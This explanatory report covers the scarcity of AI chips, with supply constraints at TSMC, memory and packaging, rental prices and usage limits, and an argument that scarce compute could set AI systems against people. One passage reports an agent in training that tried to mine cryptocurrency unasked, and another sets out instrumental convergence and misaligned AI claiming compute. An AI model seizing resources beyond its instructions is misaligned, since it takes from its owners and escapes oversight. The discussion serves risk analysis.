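# Scarce AI chips as a cause of conflict among people and between people and AI systems

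## AI chips, computing power and the claims made on them

Advanced AI systems run on specialised computer chips, and a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most capable ones. Leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want to buy more of these chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Companies and governments already compete for the supply. Some philosophers and AI safety researchers expect a further rivalry between people and AI systems that want the chips for themselves. How seriously to take that expectation depends partly on what the chips do, how fast factories can make more of them, and whether more for one user means less for others.

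### What the chips do

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic that AI requires. An AI model consists of a long list of numbers, its parameters, and using the model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions with them. Most of these operations do not depend on each other's results, so a chip that carries out thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor, which carries out a few at a time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) developed from chips for drawing images on a screen, while Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are built only for AI work. Nvidia's H100, its flagship of 2022, cost about $34,000 at release. An accelerator at full load draws around 1,000 watts, roughly as much as a running microwave oven.

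People in the field call the computing power of AI chips "compute". They measure it in arithmetic operations or in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is the work one chip does in an hour.

One of the two main ways developers use compute is to train models, which means finding good values for a model's parameters. A program feeds the model text or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for weeks, using many chips at once. OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on an estimated 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on a reported 25,000 of a newer type, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

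Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using its finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. One answer costs very little compared with a training run, but the developer pays for every answer, so the total cost rises with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource* lists other uses for AI chips, such as research experiments, producing artificial training data, and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. Many chips can do all of these jobs, so a developer short of chips has to choose between serving today's customers and building its next model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has faced this shortage, and Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* notes that customers can get worse service as a result.

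### From design to data centre

To design an Nvidia GPU, engineers write down what the chip should do, turn that into a detailed model of its circuits, and use design software to translate the model into a physical layout. Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens are among the firms that sell this software, as Wccftech's *Demystifying the AI Chip Supply Chain* explains. The design work takes a year or longer. Google's second-generation TPU came 27 months after the first, and the next two generations followed at 15-month intervals. Engineers draw up the layout for one manufacturing process, so moving the design to another factory at short notice is hard.

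Nvidia sends the finished layout to TSMC, a foundry, which is a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC's factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etches away material where the pattern leaves gaps. It then adds another layer and repeats the process, over hundreds of steps, until the transistors and the wiring above them are complete. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

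A wafer spends weeks or months in the fab. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) gives several weeks for chips in general. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated about three months for TSMC's 5-nanometre generation and expected longer for its 3-nanometre family, N3, but made that prediction before N3 reached volume production. The main AI accelerators moved to N3 in 2026.

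A saw then cuts the wafer into rectangular dies, and testers discard those with defects. A working processor die can do arithmetic faster than ordinary memory can deliver the numbers, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies with electrical connections running vertically through the silicon. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most HBM, and it is the most expensive component of the finished chip. These firms ship their stacks to TSMC for advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the processor die and the HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin layer that connects them. The H100 has six stacks around its processor, though in most versions Nvidia enables only five.

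After final tests at extreme temperatures and voltages, assemblers mount the unit on a circuit board. The board goes into a server, and the server goes into a rack in a data centre, where it needs electricity, cooling and a fast network.

Epoch AI estimates that TSMC fabricates the processor dies roughly 16 weeks before a chip ships and packages them roughly 8 weeks before, by which time the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) must be on hand. Both figures are central values with some uncertainty. Installation then takes more time. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of hardware and the first income from it, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). These estimates imply roughly four to seven months between the fabrication of a die and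 its first useful work, assuming that the design already exists and factories have room for the order.

### Stock and flow

The stock of compute is all the chips already installed, and the flow is what factories add in a year. Because a new chip does far more work than an old one, analysts convert both stock and flow into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by comparing the chips' peak rates of 8-bit operations per second. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is based on specifications, so performance in practice can differ.

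By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold a total of roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 16 million of these were running if installation took one quarter, or 12 million if it took two. Cumulative sales had tripled during the year from about 6.7 million, so 2025 alone added about 13.3 million. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. If that pace held for one more year, designers would sell about 33 million H100-equivalents in 2026 (2.5 × 13.3 million). The total would then reach some 53 million, more than 60 per cent of it sold in that one year.

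By this arithmetic, someone who owned every AI chip in the world at the end of 2025 but got none of the new ones would hold a minority of the world's compute a year later. Control over the coming years' output is therefore worth more than control over existing chips. This advantage shrinks if growth slows, as it has since 2023, when the additions were rising about sixfold per year. If production stopped, the existing stock would still remain in use for a time, since AI chips generally last for several years.

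### Why chip-hours are rival and models are not

Economists call a good rival when one person's use of it leaves less for others, as with a loaf of bread but not a recipe. Chip-hours are rival. Several users can share a chip, but only by dividing its capacity, and the hours it stands idle can't be stored for later.

In 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis and part of a second site to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips. While Anthropic is using it, xAI cannot train or run its own models there.

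A trained model is a file, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with training it. If a developer releases the file to the public, a thousand companies can use it while the developer keeps its own copy. Each running copy, however, needs its own chips or a share of someone else's. Easy copying therefore doesn't reduce the demand for compute and may well raise it, since the number of AI workers a company can run depends on how many chip-hours it can obtain. An AI system trying to run more copies of itself would also have to find hardware for them.

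### Three disputes under one name

"Conflict over compute between humans and AI" can mean several things, and they differ in who is on each side.

The most familiar competition for AI chips is among people. AI developers bid against one another for chips and data-centre space, and governments try to decide which countries may have them. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still brought in large numbers. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, published in 2022, named data centres and chip factories as possible flash points for conflict. Most of what has happened since is competition by price, contract and regulation, not conflict in the strict sense of an attempt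 to take or deny a resource by force, theft or sabotage.

A second dispute is over how much of the output of factories and power stations should go to AI rather than to other uses. The firms that make HBM also make the memory in phones, cars and games consoles, and in 2025 demand for AI chips pushed up prices in all of those industries. AI data centres also need electricity, and by late 2025 their worldwide power capacity was tens of gigawatts, on the scale of peak demand in the state of New York. Someone who complains that "AI is taking our memory chips" is talking about this competition for resources. There are people on both sides of it, including those at the companies that buy the chips and the customers who use the models.

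An AI system becomes a claimant in its own right only when it seeks computing power that nobody asked it to seek, for a purpose that is not its owner's. A chatbot uses computing power to answer a question, but the claim belongs to the user who asked and to the company that sells the service. Likewise, the claim belongs to the owner when an AI agent rents servers on the owner's instructions.

Competition for chips among people, and between AI and other uses, is well documented. The case that AI systems themselves make claims on computing power rests mostly on theory, with support from a few odd incidents. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) and Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) both report one such incident, in which researchers with ties to Alibaba found that an agent in training had tried to mine cryptocurrency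 without being instructed to. Mining turns computing power into money. Among the theoretical work, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* includes the division of compute in its examples of what future AI systems might bargain over.

### The argument in four premises

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), describes a future in which people and AI systems are two powerful parties competing for scarce resources. He writes about resources in general. Applied to compute, the argument that scarcity leads to conflict with AI systems needs four premises:

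1. The supply of compute is limited, so that what one party uses another must do without.
2. Some AI systems would want compute for ends of their own.
3. Their wants would clash with the wants of people.
4. The two sides would fail to settle the clash by agreement.

The conclusion depends on all of these premises. If chips were so plentiful that no use displaced another, no one would have a reason to fight over them. If AI systems had no goals of their own, people would still compete with each other, using AI as a tool.

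Goldstein bases the premise that AI systems would seek compute on instrumental convergence, the older idea that more power, autonomy and resources usually help a system pursue its final goal, whatever that goal is. Seeking compute does not by itself put a system in conflict with people. An AI system might seek more chips only to do better work for its users, and it would then compete for them much as one department of a firm competes with another. Goldstein's argument for conflict therefore also relies on misalignment, in which an AI system's goals differ from those its developers intended. Developers can shape a model's goals only indirectly, by training it with rewards that may poorly reflect their intentions, and a goal that looks right in training may lead to different behavior in new surroundings.

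Goldstein gives most of his attention to the premise that the parties will fail to agree, which he regards as a gap in earlier discussions of AI risk. Most conflicts of interest do not end in war, because war destroys part of what the parties are fighting over and both would do better to divide it peacefully. Anyone who predicts violence has to explain why such a division would not hold. Goldstein's explanations are that the parties may disagree about who would win, or may not trust each other to keep a bargain.

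He also limits the argument to AI systems with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems would pose little danger even if they wanted all the chips in the world. Much stronger systems would lose so little by fighting that they would gain nothing by offering a bargain.

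## What limits the number of AI chips

To make an AI accelerator, a manufacturer needs logic dies (the processor dies), HBM stacks and time on a packaging line. None of these can replace another. A company with a warehouse full of processors and no memory has nothing to sell, just as a carmaker can't make up for missing wheels with extra engines. Economists call this production with fixed proportions. The number of finished units is the smallest number that any single input allows:

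accelerators = min(D/d, H/h, P/p)

D, H and P are the numbers of dies, HBM stacks and packaging slots that suppliers can deliver in a month, and d, h and p are the numbers each accelerator needs. Suppose an accelerator needs two dies, eight HBM stacks and one packaging slot, and suppliers can deliver 3 million dies, 8 million stacks and 1.2 million slots.

| | Dies suffice for | HBM suffices for | Packaging suffices for | Accelerators made |
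|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 million | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Twice as many dies | 3.0 million | 1.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.0 million |
| Twice as much HBM | 1.5 million | 2.0 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |

Each AI chip needs dies, memory and packaging in fixed proportions, which engineers can change only by designing a new chip. Doubling the supply of dies would not raise chip output, because memory is the binding constraint, meaning the input that limits production. Doubling the supply of memory would raise output by only 20 per cent, because packaging would then become the constraint. Estimating how fast the supply of AI chips can grow therefore requires finding the tightest input and then the next tightest.

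### Packaging and memory in 2025

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and over 90 per cent of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by value, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic dies. It concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production that year.

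Epoch AI divided what the four companies used by the world's supply. To calculate their use, it estimated the number of chips of each type from the companies' revenue and average selling prices, and added changes in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then multiplied these numbers by what each chip needs, such as die area and memory capacity, with an allowance for defects.

Estimating supply took more guesswork. For logic dies, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- to 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices. TSMC has about 90 per cent of this market, so Epoch AI scaled up the result to cover the rest and arrived at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, it used the memory maker Micron's estimates of the market's size, which came to about $31.6 billion. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relied on figures from the industry watchers SemiWiki and TrendForce, and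 arrived at 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS wafers. It shifted each supply window back by the number of weeks between that production step and the chip's shipment. It then ran the calculation many times, drawing each uncertain number from a plausible range, and reported the median.

Many of these numbers are estimates of figures that companies keep secret, and Epoch AI probably understates what Google and Amazon used because it leaves out their inventories. Such errors could change a share by a few percentage points but would hardly close a gap between 12 and 90 percent.

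A high share doesn't by itself prove that an input is scarce. Few products other than AI accelerators use HBM, so accelerator designers would buy most of it even in a glut. The evidence that packaging is scarce is stronger, because Epoch AI compared use with capacity and found little idle capacity. For HBM, it compared purchases with the size of the market, which doesn't show whether factories could have made more.

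Phones, laptops and other products used the 88 per cent of wafers that did not go to logic dies for AI chips, so AI's low share did not mean that wafers were spare. AI companies could get more mainly by outbidding the makers of those products, and they had plenty of room to do so because they held only an eighth of the total.

### The move to N3 in 2026

That room shrank in 2026 as AI chips moved to N3. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X use it, as do many of the ordinary processors and network chips in the same racks. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis report (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), describes N3 capacity as one of the biggest constraints on the supply of compute, possibly the biggest. In the report's model, AI uses just under 60 per cent of N3 output in 2026 and 86 per cent in 2027.

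These shares determine how much AI companies can increase their supply by taking wafers from other buyers. With 12 per cent of the wafers, they could raise it to about eight times its current level by taking all the rest. With 60 per cent they could add two-thirds, and with 86 per cent only a sixth. Epoch AI's 12 per cent refers to a wider pool that includes 5-nanometre wafers, so the comparison is rough. Once AI companies have all the wafers, the output of AI chips can grow only as fast as TSMC adds N3 lines or designers move to N2, TSMC's newer 2-nanometre family.

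Outbidding accounts for only part of the change, since some phone makers already planned to move from N3 to N2. Chiam and colleagues also expected phone sales to fall as memory became more expensive, which would free some of the 437,000 N3 wafers they had forecast for smartphones in 2026. AI companies could use those wafers for accelerators only if they also obtained the necessary memory and packaging.

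TSMC's accounts are consistent with the shift. N3's share of the company's wafer revenue rose from 25 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 33 per cent in the third, according to 周's article on TSMC's October results, *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心*.

Memory was the other constraint. AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a form of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, partly because its vertical connections take up room on every die. Chiam and colleagues expected the ratio to approach four with the next generation, HBM4. Newer accelerators also need more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs each have 50 per cent more HBM than Blackwell, so the same amount of HBM now equips only two-thirds as many GPUs.

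Making less memory for phones and laptops would free some capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would free about 7 per cent of the year's DRAM, which in bits equals nearly 80 per cent of the demand for HBM. But HBM needs three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, so the same wafers would yield only about 27 per cent of the HBM demanded that year (80 ÷ 3). They consider a fall of 10 to 15 per cent most likely, which would yield around 11 to 16 per cent.

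Even that would depend on whether memory makers were willing to switch. They used to earn far more on HBM than on ordinary DRAM, but by early 2026 DRAM prices had risen so much that this advantage had shrunk or reversed. Chiam and colleagues think AI companies will have to offer more for HBM when they negotiate supplies for 2027.

The same researchers judged in March that packaging was still tight but easing. In July, however, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that N3, N2 and CoWoS were still in short supply late in the third quarter.

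The two accounts can be reconciled. TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for wafers it can't make, so it matches its packaging capacity to its wafer capacity, and a modest change in orders can make either one the tighter limit. AI agents, which carry out long tasks for users, caused one such change because they need more ordinary processors (CPUs) alongside the accelerators. The newest server CPUs compete with accelerators for N3 or N2 wafers and for advanced packaging. Wei said TSMC was working with its customers to decide how many wafers each kind of chip should get.

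Shortages of cheaper parts can also hold up a data centre. In July Wei said that power-management chips, which TSMC makes on decades-old processes, were in short supply, and he mentioned a lack of testing equipment. By November even blank wafers were scarce. Formosa Sumco, a Taiwanese wafer maker, was running at full capacity and rationing its smaller sizes, according to Hardwareluxx's *KI-Boom erreicht den Wafermarkt*. The company warned that the shortage could be larger than expected, because many earlier plans had not allowed for advanced logic, HBM and CoWoS all growing at once.

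### Why factories catch up slowly

Chipmaking equipment must be kept in a cleanroom, a hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. TSMC and the memory makers had run short of cleanroom space by early 2026. Chiam and colleagues expected that TSMC would be unable to fully meet demand for the next two years, however much it spent on equipment. In the meantime, TSMC has converted machines from 5-nanometre to N3 production and moved some production steps to other fabs. Chiam and colleagues predicted that its N3 lines would run above their rated capacity by the second half of 2026.

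A new fab takes well over a year to increase supply, even when TSMC already knows the process. In October 2026, TSMC announced another N3 fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, according to the Chinese transcript of its earnings call in 张's *台积电法说会*. Its second fab in Arizona was complete by then and workers were installing equipment, but TSMC didn't expect volume production there until the third quarter of 2027. A new generation of chips takes far longer. Wei said it takes five to seven years to develop A14, the successor to N2, build capacity for it and reach high-volume production.

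The expansion of every advanced fab also depends on how many EUV lithography machines ASML, the only company that makes them, can deliver. On the July call, a Morgan Stanley analyst said ASML had just announced an increase in its EUV capacity, but for 2028.

TSMC's accounts of its equipment supply have varied. In June Wei told reporters that machines for advanced chips were in short supply and that their makers blamed missing components, as Wang (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. In July the chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said he foresaw no bottleneck in TSMC's expansion plans because the company worked with its suppliers well in advance. By October he acknowledged that equipment was tight, though he again stressed early planning. Equipment could be scarce without holding up TSMC if TSMC, as the largest customer, books first. The shortage would then fall hardest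 on smaller chipmakers trying to catch up.

A factory can also raise its output by spoiling fewer dies. The share of dies that work is called the yield. Raising it from 60 to 80 per cent gives a third more good dies from the same wafers, without new buildings or machines. New products usually start with poor yields, and stacking lowers the yield of memory further. If each layer of an HBM stack had a 99 per cent chance of being assembled without a fault, and one bad layer ruined the whole stack, 92 per cent of eight-layer stacks would work, but only 89 per cent of twelve-layer stacks. Google and Amazon are both moving from eight layers to twelve. Chiam and colleagues report that the memory makers also struggled to reach good yields on HBM4 at the speeds Nvidia wanted, with Micron behind SK Hynix and Samsung. Improving packaging yields would add less output, since TSMC's largest CoWoS packages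 in volume production already have a yield of 98 per cent or more, according to 周.

Chipmakers also limit expansion because they fear building too much capacity. A fab costs its owner nearly as much idle as busy, so the owner loses money if demand falls short. If demand exceeds capacity, the owner still sells everything it makes, and customers wait. In the memory business, shortages often lead to expansions that end in oversupply and low prices, as Tom's Hardware points out in *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request*.

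TSMC also cannot work out how much to build by adding up its customers' forecasts. Wei told analysts that he believed every customer, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". For example, two chip designers may each expect to win the same cloud company's business, so adding their honest forecasts together would count its demand twice. TSMC therefore makes its own estimate, and also looks at the cloud companies that buy from its customers. According to the Russian technology site ServerNews, it sends staff to American construction sites to check whether the data centres are being built and will have electricity. If chips arrived before the data centres were ready, they would sit in storage, and TSMC would have expanded needlessly.

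TSMC's spending record reflects this caution. According to Chiam and colleagues, its capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI boom began in late 2022. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reports that the company has spent around 30 per cent of its revenue on plant and equipment for the past three years. Its 2026 budget is about 35 per cent of that year's expected revenue, which comes to roughly $176 billion when its forecast for the last quarter is added to its quarterly results. TSMC is building more mainly because it earns more, and it has raised the share of revenue it spends only modestly.

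### TSMC's expansion

In January 2026 TSMC planned capital spending of $52 billion to $56 billion for the year. It raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and kept it there in October, Focus Taiwan reported in *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the money goes to advanced processes, and another 10 to 20 per cent goes to packaging, testing, mask-making and other items. Wei gave rising demand as the main reason for the July increase but added that equipment had become more expensive, so the extra money buys proportionally less capacity. Huang expects total spending from 2026 to 2028 to be well above that of the previous three years. Analysts' forecasts for 2027 average $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion, according to 张.

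Nearly 20 TSMC factories were under construction in October. The company plans thirteen in Taiwan and five or six abroad, including packaging plants. Fabs in Arizona and Japan would also lessen the world's reliance on an island that a war could cut off. TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it has made an exception for N3:

| N3 fab | Planned start of volume production |
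|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional fab | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

A new fab produces few wafers at first, and a finished accelerator is ready about four months after its die leaves the fab. The two fabs that open in 2027 will therefore probably add few chips that year and many more in 2028. TSMC also expects its annual N2 capacity to more than double in 2027. This should free up N3 capacity as phone processors move to N2, with accelerators following later.

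Outsiders have to estimate the numbers for packaging. Figures used by Epoch AI put capacity at 65,000 to 75,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2025. According to Asianet Newsable, the Taiwanese newspaper China Times expects more than 130,000 a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, along with a price rise of 10 to 20 per cent that TSMC is said to be considering. The research firm DIGITIMES forecasts that customers will need 2.165 million wafers in 2027, an average of about 180,000 a month, as the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity climbed steadily from 130,000 a month at the start of 2027 to 200,000 at the end, it would average 165,000, slightly too little for the year as a whole but enough by its last months. Packaging lines are quicker to add than fabs, but in July their equipment took at least seven to nine months to arrive, and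 its makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up the orders, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*.

TSMC has never published the size of the overall gap between demand and supply. In July a Deutsche Bank analyst suggested that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by 30 to 50 per cent, and asked whether the true figure was higher. Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". A month earlier he had told shareholders that it would be a long time before TSMC could meet demand (Morales 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, 'It will be a long time'*). He expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030, though he isn't sure it will stay strong throughout. ServerNews reports that in October TSMC repeated that AI companies wanted more than it could supply, but did not directly answer when asked whether the wafer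 shortage would get worse in 2027.

TSMC has an interest in describing demand as enormous because it sells chips and shares. Its investment is better evidence of what it expects than its statements are, because it loses money if it builds fabs that nobody needs. That investment suggests that TSMC expects several more years of growth but doesn't believe everything its customers tell it about demand.

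The memory shortage may last as long as the shortage of logic chips. Chiam and colleagues expected in March that server demand would more than offset weak phone and computer sales over the following two years, keeping DRAM in short supply into 2028. Large chipmakers have planned major expansions for 2027 and 2028, according to Formosa Sumco. Wei was more hopeful in June, at least about the industry as a whole. He thought suppliers would find a balance because they didn't want to suffer for a third year in a row, and that PC makers would cope by building machines with less memory.

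### Other producers

Outside packaging companies can help soonest. TSMC has passed CoWoS work to ASE of Taiwan and Amkor of the United States before, and DIGITIMES expects them to take on much of the packaging for two new server processors, AMD's Venice and Nvidia's Vera, which would leave TSMC more room to package accelerators. DIGITIMES forecasts demand of 466,000 wafers for the two companies in 2027, five and a half times as much as in 2026. By the end of 2027, ASE could handle 45,000 wafers a month and Amkor 20,000, together about a third of what China Times expects from TSMC.

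Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which links the dies through small silicon bridges set into the board beneath them instead of a large connecting layer. Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips in the first half of 2027, and Google for its ninth-generation TPU in the first half of 2028. Wei says he welcomes the competition. More packaging elsewhere lets TSMC sell more wafers, which are the larger part of its business. Once packaging is no longer the scarcest input, though, more packaging lines at ASE or Intel won't increase chip output until someone produces more wafers and memory, because chips need all three in fixed proportions.

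Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make comparable logic chips. Chiam and colleagues report that Samsung has won orders for two generations of Tesla's AI chips, which TSMC will also make, and has entered the supply chain for Nvidia's data-centre products. They add that American companies can earn the government's goodwill by giving work to Intel. Wei argues that no customer can switch quickly, and that people are often wrong to think of it as buying milk at a different shop. A customer has to learn the new process, make test chips, adapt its design and wait for capacity, which takes about five years in all.

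Wei has an obvious interest in saying so, and Tesla's arrangement shows that a designer can prepare one chip for two foundries if it starts long before it needs the chips. A company that first approached Samsung or Intel during the 2026 shortage is unlikely to get large volumes before the end of the decade, unless Wei's estimate is much too pessimistic. Companies that started earlier will benefit sooner, but TSMC had about 90 per cent of advanced production in 2025, so doubling the output of all its rivals would add only about a tenth to the world's supply.

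Elon Musk wants to bypass the existing foundries. Terafab, which Tesla and SpaceX plan to build in Texas with Intel's participation, would make logic and memory and package them on one site. Musk's initial goal is 100,000 wafers a month, more than a third of what the world's advanced fabs produced in 2025 by Epoch AI's count. So far the project consists of plans, tax agreements and a small research fab, on which construction began in April 2026. An agreement with Texas authorities schedules construction of the main plant from December 2026 to December 2028. TSMC needs most of a year to go from a finished building to volume production, so Terafab is unlikely to add much to chip supply before 2029, and it could be delayed. SpaceX told investors in May that the project was at a very early stage and that neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay in it. TSMC's involvement could improve the project's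 chances. In October Wei confirmed talks about using some of Terafab's capacity, on condition that TSMC runs the factory.

The slowest route would be for TSMC to start making advanced memory chips. *TSMC Weighs Making Advanced Memory Chips to Capture More AI Spending* (Liu) cites two people with direct knowledge of the matter who say the company is considering this. Nvidia asked for the product, 3D DRAM, which stacks several levels of memory cells within one chip. TSMC might build a plant or buy one and convert it, but the report gave no starting date, according to *不給韓廠賺了？* (聯合新聞網). TSMC replied that it didn't comment on rumours and remained focused on making logic chips for others. Industry figures in Taiwan thought a large-scale entry unlikely in the near term, according to *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia* (Hsiao, 2026).

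Even if TSMC went ahead, it would have to master a kind of manufacturing it has never done on a large scale. The established memory makers are years away from selling 3D DRAM, and Micron plans at least four more generations of conventional DRAM first. Tom's Hardware concludes that the technology can't relieve the memory shortage for at least five years. By then, the expansions already under way may have ended the shortage or created another glut.

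## How to tell scarcity, shortage and glut apart

The argument about conflict depends on the difference between scarcity and shortage, which news reports often treat as the same thing. Compute is scarce if, were it free, people would use more of it than exists, so that one use displaces another. There is a shortage when buyers can't get as much as they want at the going price, and a glut when sellers can't find buyers for all they have at that price. A price increase can therefore turn a shortage into a glut while compute stays scarce.

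Suppose data centres can supply 100 million chip-hours a day. Users would take 160 million a day if chip-hours were free, and 10 million fewer for every dollar added to the hourly price.

| Price per chip-hour | Users want | Data centres can supply | State of the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 120 million | 100 million | Shortage of 20 million |
| $6 | 100 million | 100 million | Balance |
| $8 | 80 million | 100 million | Glut of 20 million |

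Compute is scarce in all three rows, because people want 160 million chip-hours a day and only 100 million are available. Raising the price to $6 would end the shortage and cutting it to $6 would end the glut, but only another 60 million chip-hours a day would end the scarcity.

Investors also use "glut" for a time when rents are too low to repay the cost of the chips. The owners and their lenders lose money, but every chip may be busy and users may still be competing for time on them.

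### Physical limits, market power and policy

Compute can be scarce because producers cannot make more of it, because a seller prefers to sell less, or because a government forbids a sale.

A limit on supply is physical when paying a higher price can't increase supply until someone builds more capacity. TSMC's full N3 lines and the lack of cleanroom space are physical limits.

A company with market power can make chips scarcer by deliberately leaving some idle. If one company owned all 100 million chip-hours in the example and running them cost almost nothing, it would earn $600 million a day at $6 per chip-hour. At $8 it would sell only 80 million hours but earn $640 million, so it would leave a fifth of its chips idle. A competitor could end that part of the scarcity by renting out chips more cheaply.

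Policy limits tend to produce different prices on the two sides of a border. Waters (2026), a newsletter writer who is openly pessimistic about the AI boom, gives an example from November 2026. Chips had piled up in one region under new American licensing rules, and an Asian provider there was renting out Nvidia's B200 chip for $5.00 an hour, while the market median was $8.19.

Idle capacity helps to tell these causes apart. Chip factories had very little of it in 2026, so physical limits explain most of the short-run scarcity. Slow expansion is harder to interpret, because new fabs take years to build, but a company with 90 per cent of the market also risks less by making its customers wait.

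### What prices and queues reveal

Suppose users in the example come to want 40 million more chip-hours at every price. If sellers let the price move, it rises from $6 to $10, and everyone willing to pay $10 gets the hours they want. If sellers hold the price at $6, users ask for 140 million hours but get only 100 million. The sellers then have to ration the hours by serving whoever comes first, capping each customer's use or favouring some customers over others.

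Prices can hold steady during a shortage and rise without one, so an observer also has to look at queues. High prices without queues mean compute is scarce but available to those who pay. Queues or caps at steady prices mean a shortage, and unsold stock at falling prices means a glut.

Sellers have reasons to accept queues instead of raising prices. Long contracts fix many prices in advance, and sudden increases anger customers. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Lennart Heim, former head of compute research at the RAND Corporation, said AI companies preferred to limit use so that everybody got some access, though he expected them to raise prices eventually.

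### The usage limits of spring 2026

In late March 2026, some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's Claude models used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that their allowances would run down faster at peak hours. It also stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions.

Limits alone don't prove a shortage, because providers would need some limit even if chips were plentiful. A subscriber on a flat rate pays nothing extra for one more question, but ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as Heim pointed out. Better evidence is that Anthropic tightened the limits on existing subscribers, then loosened them once it had more chips. When it leased the Colossus 1 data centre in May, it promised to end peak-hour throttling for two of its subscription plans, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's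 inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

Part of this shortage was specific to Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported in April that OpenAI had more compute and responded to the peak-hour caps by saying it would double its own limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity, which could bankrupt the company if demand fell short.

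Rental prices show that the squeeze reached well beyond one company. The rent for an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen by around 30 per cent since November because customers who couldn't get newer models turned to older ones, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*. Chips normally lose value as faster ones arrive. In March Chiam and colleagues asked every neocloud they knew (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) for a small cluster, but other customers had already taken them all. Prices were rising, but not fast enough to bring demand into line with supply, so this was a shortage in the strict sense.

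It eased briefly in June. The hourly rent of a B200, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, fell from $6.11 on 30 May to $4.22 on 21 June, according to Ornn, which tracks rental prices. *Alarmzeichen für NVIDIA-Aktie?* (2026) attributes much of the fall to customers who had overspent on AI. Uber, for instance, had used up its annual AI budget by April and then capped each employee's spending. But B200 rents rose by 48 per cent between late August and late November, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter on the technology industry.

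### The overhang of November 2026

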